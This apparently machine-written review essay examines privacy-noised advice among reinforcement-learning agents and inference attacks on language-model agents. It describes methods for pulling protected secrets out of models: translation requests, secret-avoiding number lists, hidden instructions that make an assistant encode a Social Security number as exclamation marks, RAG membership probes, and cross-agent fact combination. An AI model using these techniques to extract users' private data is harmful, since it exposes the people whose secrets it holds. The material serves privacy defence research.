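| Medium | 30% | 14,846 | 2,470 | 1,598 |
| Medium | 40% | 15,640 | 2,660 | 1,878 |
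| Large | 0% | 45,488 | 71,479 | 61,694 |
| Large | 30% | 164,853 | 95,173 | 73,741 |
| Large | 40% | 245,426 | 146,296 | 103,787 |

False advisors slowed BRNES much less than they slowed the protocol of da Silva and colleagues. On the medium grid, 40% false advisors made that protocol 21 times slower, but BRNES only 1.6 times slower. Without false advisors, BRNES was slower than the other protocol on every grid, by a factor of 6 on the small one, 1.6 on the medium one and 1.4 on the large one.

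These factors reflect more than the added noise, because the two methods also differ in other ways. BRNES sends Q-values instead of actions, queries only the advisors in a zone around the advisee, and gives their advice a weight of 15%. Hossain and colleagues attribute part of the extra time to choosing the zone and averaging the advice. Measured in steps instead of seconds, BRNES stayed close to the older protocol when all the advisors were honest, so much of the delay may have been computing time.

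Hossain and colleagues ran BRNES without the privacy noise in their inference test, but they did not report time to goal for that version, so their results don't isolate the noise's effect on performance. They also did not test agents that learn without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy advice helped.

The advice may have helped very little. At ε = 1, a BRNES answer preserves on average only 7% of the difference between any two Q-values. In the row from the first section, "right" is worth 8, "up" 5.9 and the other two moves 5.12. If an advisee already has these values and mixes in one scrambled answer at a weight of 15%, the lead of "right" over "up" shrinks from 2.1 to about 1.8, and even the worst answer leaves it at 1.35. The low weight means the noise does little harm, but good advice would also have little effect.

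Hossain and colleagues also varied ε. As expected, agents took fewer steps and earned more reward at larger values, and with 30% false advisors on the medium grid they converged faster at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.01. However, a BRNES advisor keeps each Q-value 30% of the time at ε = 1 and 25.05% of the time at ε = 0.01, when pure chance would give 25%. Both settings are close to random, so comparing them gives little evidence of how much performance agents lose when advice is noisy rather than exact.

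*Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a better idea of how the benefit of advice declines as the advice becomes less certain, although this uncertainty is not privacy noise. Its learner had to cross a grid with holes, and it learned faster when the advice was more certain. At an uncertainty of 0.8, advice about every cell still helped, but advice about only the holes and the goal made almost no difference.

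### Can noise make agents learn better?

Ye and colleagues argue that it can. In their robot experiments, agents with differential advising took 15–20% fewer steps than agents using the protocol of da Silva and colleagues, and 40% fewer than agents without advice. But the agents with differential advising also received more advice, because they could use advice from similar states. Ye and colleagues did not test this without noise, so the extra advice could explain the whole gain.

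They also offer a proof that noise with a mean of zero raises an agent's average reward, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. They define the average reward in a state as the sum of π(a) · Q(a) over all actions, where π(a) is the probability of taking action a. Noise changes this sum by

Σ π(a) · noise(a)

Laplace noise is symmetric around zero, so this change is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average is zero.

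The proof goes wrong when it handles probabilities. It puts the chance of a gain larger than δ at ½ · e^(−δ/b), where b is the noise scale, and this is never more than one half. It then raises the figure to the power t to cover t learning steps, which makes it smaller still, and requires the result to exceed 1 − β. The final condition is

0 < δ < −(ΔQ/ε) · (1/t) · ln(2 − 2β)

At 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and the upper limit is negative, so no gain satisfies the condition. The limit is positive only when the confidence is below 50%.

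The quantity in the proof is also the agent's estimate, not the reward it receives. Noise affects the reward only by changing the agent's actions, and if the Q-values are accurate, any change lowers the reward. With the noise scale of 3 that Ye and colleagues calculate, an agent choosing between "right" and "up" by their noisy values picks "up" about a third of the time, which reduces its reward by 0.7 points on average.

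Noise raises the largest estimate. If two moves are each worth 5 and each value receives separate noise of scale 3, the larger noisy value averages 7.25. Q-learning updates use the largest value in the next state, so an agent that writes noisy advice into its table may overestimate its future rewards.

Noise is more useful when the Q-values are wrong. An agent that has settled on a long route may find a shorter one when a noisy answer sends it off course. The algorithm studied by Lu and colleagues adds noise to encourage such exploration. But an agent can explore without noise in its advice, as BRNES agents do by occasionally moving at random, and it can explore less as it learns. Privacy noise at a fixed ε doesn't shrink when exploration stops being useful.

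### How noise hides false advice

Hossain and La consider an advisee that compares each Q-value it receives with a historical value and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. The threshold can be low if honest advisors send exact values, but if they add noise, a low threshold sets off constant false alarms. The advisee then has to raise the threshold, which lets a false advisor distort its answers more without being caught.

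If the advisee tolerates false alarms on 1% of honest values, ordinary Laplace noise requires a threshold of 4.6 times the noise scale. Hossain and La's algorithm uses a scale of 1.15, so the threshold is 5.3, far more than the 2.1 points by which "right" leads "up". Their text gives a scale of 11.5, which would raise the threshold to 53. Their Q-values span only 11.5, so the alarm would never sound.

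The advisee could detect a steady bias by averaging many answers from the same advisor. But the same calculation lets a curious advisee recover the advisor's exact Q-values. If the advisor stores its noise and reuses it to stop that attack, honest advisees can no longer detect bias this way.

Under BRNES, checking single answers can't catch false advice, because an honest advisor often sends its values in the wrong order. At ε = 1, an honest advisor's value for "right" is only 0.14 higher than its value for "up" on average. A false advisor that always sends the row's highest value for "up" and its lowest for "right" makes "up" higher by 2.88. It cancels out about 20 honest advisors, compared with 1.4 if the honest ones sent exact values. The false answer also looks normal, since an honest advisor would send the same two numbers about 11% of the time.

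This is an instance of a general weakness of local differential privacy. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) illustrates it with participants who each hold +1 or −1 and want to know the average. Suppose there are 100 of them and each reports its true number 55% of the time, which gives ε of about 0.2. To correct for the noise, the collector has to multiply the average report by 10, which also multiplies the effect of a lie. One participant that changes its report from −1 to +1 moves the estimate by 0.2 instead of 0.02, and ten of them can move it across the whole range. Cheu and colleagues proved that every protocol in which participants send their noisy data in a single round has a similar weakness, which gets worse as ε falls.

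Hossain and La tested false advisors that disguise their distortions as privacy noise. They used ε = 1, repeated each experiment ten times and measured the agents' performance on the 10 by 10 grid over 5,000 episodes.

| False advisors | Average steps to goal | Episodes to best reward | Episodes to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.52 | 2,500 | 2,360 |
| 20% | 11.33 | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 12.36 | 4,000 | 3,280 |

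Agents took 51% more steps with 20% false advisors and 64% more with 40%. This is good evidence that false advice of this kind does harm, but weaker evidence that privacy noise is the cause, because Hossain and La did not run the same test without noise or at other values of ε. They used a set of 100 random numbers to check whether the distortions escape detection, but report no detection rates for the learning agents.

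### Does weighting the advice help?

Advisees in Hossain and La's experiment gave advice a weight of only 10% and asked only the advisors in a zone around them. These two BRNES defences against false advisors did not prevent the damage, and they appear to be the only countermeasures tested on advisors that add privacy noise to their answers.

Giving advice a low weight limits the effect of one round, but the effect can build up over many rounds. With the settings published for BRNES, an advisee asks for advice on nearly every visit to a cell after its first hundred visits there. Each time, it mixes the advice into its own values at a weight of 15%, then shifts the value of the move it takes 10% of the way towards its own experience. If the advice stays the same, it eventually accounts for 57% of that move's value, and for nearly all of the value of moves the advisee seldom takes.

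Suppose five advisors answer without noise, and two of them falsely report 10 for "left" and −1.5 for "right". The advisee's value for "right" falls towards 5.8 while its value for "left" rises towards 7.1, so it wrongly goes left. With only one false advisor, "right" still has the higher value, 6.9 to 6.1. BRNES withstood 40% false advisors in its own tests, but those advisors used a cruder method than those in the follow-up.

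### Robust averages

An advisee could instead take the median of the answers for each move, or drop the highest and lowest before averaging. In the example with two false advisors out of five, the median still gives the correct values of 8 for "right" and 5.12 for "left".

Noise weakens this defence. When two answers are falsely low, the median is the lowest of the three honest answers. With Laplace noise, that answer is on average 1.1 times the noise scale below the true value. At a scale of 1.15, the medians would average 6.7 for "right" and 6.4 for "left", so the advisee could barely tell them apart. At a scale of 11.5, the false advisors could shift each median by about 13 points.

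No averaging method avoids this completely. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, describe a lower bound on the squared error when participants use local differential privacy and a share η of them may lie. One term of this bound is η/ε². Cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 therefore reduces the share of liars a system can tolerate, for the same error, by a factor of about 100.

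Allouah and colleagues also describe averaging methods that come close to this bound but are too slow for large neural networks, because their running time grows with the cube of the number of values in a message. They would be fast enough for a row of four Q-values, but nobody seems to have tried them on advice. The closest test of robust cooperation is *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), which studies agents that share what they learn about the payoffs of several options. Cooperation still beat learning alone if each agent had at least 3f + 1 neighbours, where f is the largest possible number of false agents. With nine neighbours, as on the medium grid, an agent could tolerate two false agents.

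### Learning whom to trust

An advisee can also limit an advisor's influence based on the advisor's record. In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents playing the video game Pommerman rated their advisors separately from their own policy, and listened more to good advisors and less to bad ones than agents using competing methods did. These advisors added no privacy noise, and such noise would make the ratings take longer to form.

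Ranking the advisors isn't enough if all of them are bad. In *BaRe-Mem*, Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) tested a language model that receives advice from six others. On harder tasks, Qwen3-14B got 66.5% of answers right alone. With ordinary advice, its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 50.6% as the share of misleading answers rose from none to all. Weighting advisors by their record helped, but accuracy still ended up lower than when the model worked alone. The full method, which can also ignore the advice, never fell below 68.6%, but it relies on finding out afterwards which answers were correct. An advisee in a grid gets similar feedback from its own rewards, so the option to ignore advice would be easy to add to BRNES.

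### Proving that the noise is honest

An advisor could also prove that it drew its noise at random. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) does this for published counts with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The publisher commits to secret random bits that it can't change later, and a public coin toss then decides which bits to flip. The publisher cannot choose the resulting noise, and nobody else can see it. By the paper's formula, one count at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ takes about 1,220 such bits. *VDDP* (2025) reports a method that produces proofs 50 to about 4 million times faster than an earlier one.

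*Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2021) covers the kind of randomised response that BRNES is based on. Its mechanism lets the receiver check that the sender followed the agreed probabilities without learning the true value. A false advisor can then lie only about its Q-values, and the noise weakens its lie as much as it weakens honest advice. In the BRNES example, the false advisor would cancel out 1.4 honest advisors instead of 20. The check needs a fixed list of possible values, so BRNES would first need the repair described earlier.

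None of these proofs shows that the advice is good. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) also checks that the input is authentic, but an advisor's Q-values come from its own learning, so an outside party would have to certify them. Statistical detection doesn't need this certification. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) identifies false participants by unusual patterns in their reports, with 100% accuracy in almost all its tests, but acknowledges that detection is not always possible against attackers that adapt. An advisee that hears from only a few neighbours would also have far fewer reports to compare. These proofs and detectors were built for collecting statistics, and no published test appears to have applied them to advisors.

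## Do repeated questions also draw private information out of language-model agents?

Repeated questions also draw private information out of language-model agents, although there is no Q-table to copy. The secret may be a document, a confidential instruction, a user's illness or the most a buyer will pay. It is usually in the model's context, the text the model reads before answering. An attacker can ask anything in any words, so the advisor's owner can't list the possible queries or recognise every repeat.

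Attackers can often persuade a model to reveal a secret directly, so inference attacks matter for the models that refuse. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the instructions of 363 models and told each one never to reveal it. An AI attacker steered by a human extracted the code from 296 of them, most often through requests involving translation.

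### Reading a secret from harmless answers

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as a game in which the attacker sends k permitted prompts to a model that holds a secret, then guesses the secret from the k replies. The researchers told eight commercial models to protect a number, and the models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The attacker instead asked for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers of the same length as the secret. If a model avoids the number it is protecting, that number will be missing from such lists.

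Suppose the secret is a two-digit code, and each reply lists 20 numbers that the model picks uniformly at random from the other 99 codes. After ten replies, about 13 of the 99 have not appeared, so the attacker can't tell which missing code is the secret. After 50 replies, there is a 0.4% chance that any of the 99 is still missing. Repeated queries average out the randomness, as they do with Laplace noise, but the bias against the secret remains.

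Real models favour some numbers and only partly avoid the secret, so Fairoze and colleagues planted their own secrets, collected the replies, and trained a neural network to infer the secret from them. With the best prompts, the network recovered every two-digit code in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit codes from Claude and 44% from Gemini. Against Claude, the attacker did best by asking for numbers that began with the digits already recovered. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable at four digits.

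Stricter instructions can make the leak worse. When Claude had a one-line instruction to keep the number private, the attacker guessed each digit no better than chance, but the attacker got 64% of digits right when Claude had a long confidentiality policy. Gemini leaked strongly under every wording.

Language models can also leak private information through the text they write. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) told models to hide a secret word while writing a story, then asked a second model which of two words was the secret. The writing models avoided the word, and the second model could detect this. Short jokes did not reveal the secret because the models told the same few jokes whatever it was.

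### Combining the answers of several agents

An attacker can also combine facts from different agents that are harmless on their own. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios to test this. In one example, the first agent has customers' names, the second has their purchases, and the third has their insurance claims. Together, their answers reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart. The scenarios also include honest queries that need facts from several agents.

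The attacker was the model Qwen3-32B, and the researchers gave it a correct plan of what to ask. The test therefore measures what the agents would give away to an attacker that already knows where to look. The defending agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, and used one of these methods:

- Plain reasoning: the agent thinks step by step about each question, using only its own data.
- Reasoning about intent: the agent estimates from past questions what the asker already knows and could infer next.
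- Repeated voting: one agent judges the question several times and refuses if any vote is against answering.
- Joint decision: the agents share their records of past questions and answers, then vote. One vote against is enough to refuse.

Each cell of the table gives the share of attacks that failed, followed by the share of honest queries that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
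|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Reasoning about intent | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Repeated voting | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| Joint decision | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

With plain reasoning, Qwen and Gemini gave no real protection, since attacks succeeded exactly as often as honest queries. The failed attacks therefore probably failed because the models made ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes may also explain some of the failed attacks under the stronger defences.

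Reasoning about intent stopped most attacks, but on Qwen and Gemini it also lowered the success rate of honest queries by 12 to 13 percentage points. The joint decision avoided that drop. Even so, at best, the honest query succeeded and the attack failed in 62% of matched pairs.

For the three stronger defences, the researchers told the agents which combinations of facts were sensitive, information that a real organisation may not have. The tests also used a single attacker. Someone who split the questions among several identities could get past a check on each asker's history, just as separate privacy budgets fail when advisees collude.

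### What a series of offers reveals

A negotiating agent answers a similar question in every round: how much will you pay now? Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, studies what an observer can learn from the offers alone. Her simulated buyer has a private limit θ and makes this offer in round t of T:

o_t = o₁ + (θ − o₁) · (t/T)^α

Here o₁ is the starting point and α sets how quickly the buyer concedes. Suppose the buyer starts from $2,000, its limit is $5,000, there are three rounds and α is 1. It offers $3,000, then $4,000, then $5,000. A seller that knows the formula and the number of rounds can work out the limit from the first two offers and then refuse to settle for less.

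Rani's defence adds Gaussian noise to each offer, with standard deviation

σ_t = σ_max · (1 − t/T)^β

It then lowers any offer above the buyer's limit to that limit. In the main experiment, σ_max was 0.25 and the noise never fell below 0.05. The possible limits ran from $2,000 to $8,000, so if that range corresponds to 0 to 1, these settings equal $1,500 and $300. The table uses these settings with β = 1 for a seller that considers limits of $5,000 and $5,600 equally likely, and it ignores the effect of lowering offers to the limit.

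| Round | Offer before noise, limit $5,000 | Offer before noise, limit $5,600 | Standard deviation of noise | Seller's best chance of naming the right limit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $3,200 | $1,000 | 54% |
| 2 | $4,000 | $4,400 | $500 | 66% |
| 3 | $5,000 | $5,600 | $300 | 86% |

Rani adds most of the noise in the early rounds because she considers those offers the most revealing. In her formula, however, the limit influences each offer more than the one before, so she adds less noise as the offers reveal more.

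Capping offers at the private limit makes this worse. The noise would push half of third offers above $5,000, and the buyer would lower each of those to exactly $5,000. A seller that dealt with the same buyer several times would see that number recur. Rani acknowledges this kind of leak and recommends a public ceiling instead. Her privacy proof assumes a public ceiling, but her experiments used the private limit.

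The formal guarantee is weak. Two limits count as neighbouring inputs if they differ by at most Δ, and the total privacy loss is the sum of Δ/σ_t over the rounds. With the experiments' Δ of 1 and the noise in the table, the total is 6 + 12 + 20 = 38. Rani concedes that the total may be large. The total is also an underestimate, because the standard formula for Gaussian noise includes a factor of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), which is about 4.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

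The evidence for the defence therefore comes from 3,000 simulated negotiations. Three machine-learning attackers tried to guess the limit to within 5% of the range, or $300. They succeeded 82–83% of the time without noise and 33–40% of the time with it. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed about 10% of the time. An attacker that adapted to the noise succeeded only 34% of the time, but a stronger one should do much better. With the settings in the table, a seller that knew the formula and the starting point could get within $300 about 72% of the time after three offers.

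The noise reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations about 1.4 times as long. The final price divided by the buyer's limit rose from 0.890 to 0.908, so the buyer paid slightly more, although Rani reports this as a slight improvement in the buyer's results. At the highest noise level, the buyer paid 95% of its limit.

Rani's offers come from a formula, not a language model, but language models can try the same inference. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, instructs a model playing the buyer to infer the seller's hidden type from the seller's prices and wording.

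### Finding out whether a document is in the database

Many language-model agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents in a database and gives them to the model along with the question. If the database is private, an attacker may want to know whether it contains a particular document. For example, if the database covers patients with one disease, finding someone's record there reveals their diagnosis.

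In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) test whether a document is in a system's database by asking the same question repeatedly. Their attacker already has a version of the document, a question about it and the correct answer. The attacker sends the question with only the first few words of the document, then with longer and longer openings. If the document is in the database, the system can find it from a short opening and answer correctly. Otherwise, the model has too little information, so it guesses or replies that it doesn't know. The attacker scores how close each reply is to the correct answer and divides the score by the number of words supplied, so early correct answers count most.

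The researchers tested this on CNN news articles with a small model, Gemma-1.1-2B, and gave the attacker only a paraphrase of each article. The attack reached an AUC of 0.80 using the shortest 10% of the openings and 0.89 using all of them. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of absent articles, it found 20% and 26% of those present, respectively. The attack was weaker on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

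Other attacks use fewer or more natural questions. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes one that asks several different questions about a document and relies on the system inventing an answer or refusing when the document is missing. *E-MIA* (2026) disguises its questions as an ordinary reading exam and combines the results into one score.

As a defence, Kulkarni and colleagues had the model answer several times from different documents, then write a final answer from the most common words. This cut the attack's detection rate by up to a factor of five at low false-alarm rates, but it has no formal guarantee. Private versions of this voting usually choose documents at random, which reduces the privacy loss. A retrieval system always picks the closest matches, so it doesn't get this reduction, and its privacy losses add up quickly.

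*Private-RAG* (2025) makes the privacy budget last longer by giving each document its own privacy filter, so a question about gardening uses none of a medical record's budget. Separate budgets did not work for the rows of a Q-table, because a single reward affects many rows, but they work better for documents as long as each secret appears in only one document.

According to *ScoreShield* (2026), private retrieval systems can answer around 100 questions within a total privacy budget of ε = 10. A noisy Q-table could usefully answer far fewer, but an ε of 10 guarantees almost no protection. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of this field, finds that researchers now try to protect a running service instead of a single answer, but that the way they report privacy budgets has not caught up with this change.

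### Leaks while agents cooperate

Agents also reveal private information when nobody is attacking them. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) ran 200 negotiations of up to ten rounds among three to seven agents. Each agent held private facts, and GPT-5 judged afterwards whether the conversation had revealed them fully or in part.

| Model | Private facts leaked, no instruction | Private facts leaked, told what to protect |
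|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

The leaks accumulated over the rounds, and three of the models had revealed much of their eventual total by the second or third round. The agents rarely reached agreement. GPT-4 did so most often, in 13.5% of negotiations without instructions on what to protect and 9.2% with them.

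These rates may not apply to everyday tasks. *PiSAs* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark, points out that MAGPIE's designers made the private facts necessary for reaching agreement.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on routine messages, such as a reply to someone booking a hotel. Each model acted as an assistant that knew a sensitive fact about its user that the task did not require. A second model read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the user. When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the fact in fewer than 1% of cases. The second model still inferred it in 25%, 16% and 16% of cases respectively, after the researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the assistant did not have the fact. For instance, a request for a low-sodium meal suggested high blood pressure, and a request for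 a fridge to store medicine suggested diabetes.

Huang and colleagues sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the fact. Their figures therefore account for some repetition, but the guesser read each reply separately. A recipient that compared all five might infer more. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer did not clearly help.

### Refusals that give information away

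In the advising schemes for small agents, a refusal revealed roughly how often the advisor had visited a state. A language model's refusal can depend on the secret. Serpa and colleagues asked three models to repeat a list of random three-character strings. When the list included the first three characters of the secret code, MiMo-V2.6-Pro refused 8 times out of 20 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 times out of 20. Neither model refused any of 20 lists without those characters. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated every list.

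An attacker could use this to test guesses. There are 238,328 possible three-character strings of letters and digits, but one list can hold dozens of them. Once the attacker finds a fragment, it knows the first two characters of the next one, which leaves only 62 possibilities. If a model refuses 40% of lists that contain a real fragment, sending each list six times would reveal the fragment 95% of the time. Serpa and colleagues tested only one fragment and did not try to recover a whole code this way.

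Language models sometimes quote a secret while refusing to reveal it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 attempts to get a protected value from models that had already read it. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals.

### Budgets for free text

The composition rules apply to language models as they do to any other advisor, but they require a known privacy loss (ε) for each answer, which ordinary models don't have. Capping the number of questions therefore gives an attacker fewer chances to extract private information but doesn't bound how much can leak in total.

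Attackers can also do most of their work where such a cap doesn't apply. Fairoze and colleagues trained their decoder on the public version of each model, using secrets they had planted, so the victim's own agent would receive only the last few questions. In another test, they targeted a personal assistant that held a nine-digit US Social Security number. They sent it a message with hidden instructions to show the first digit as a number of exclamation marks, then a second message asking for the rest in the same way. These two messages recovered the whole number in 74% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A per-session budget would have to be very small to prevent that, and an attacker could open another session anyway.

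Sensitivity is harder to apply to language models. A designer can calculate how much a reward changes a Q-value, but changing one word in a document can change a model's whole reply. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that if the secret is a short code, developers could train the model to produce every possible code equally often. They see no clear way to do this for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the alternatives the model would have to produce equally often.

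The simplest protection is to keep the secret out of the model's context. Huang and colleagues propose removing sensitive facts that a task doesn't need before the model writes its reply. If the model has never read a fact and nothing else it reads depends on that fact, repeated questions can't extract it. This would work for the hotel booking, which doesn't require the guest's diagnosis, but not for a buyer's agent, which needs its price limit.
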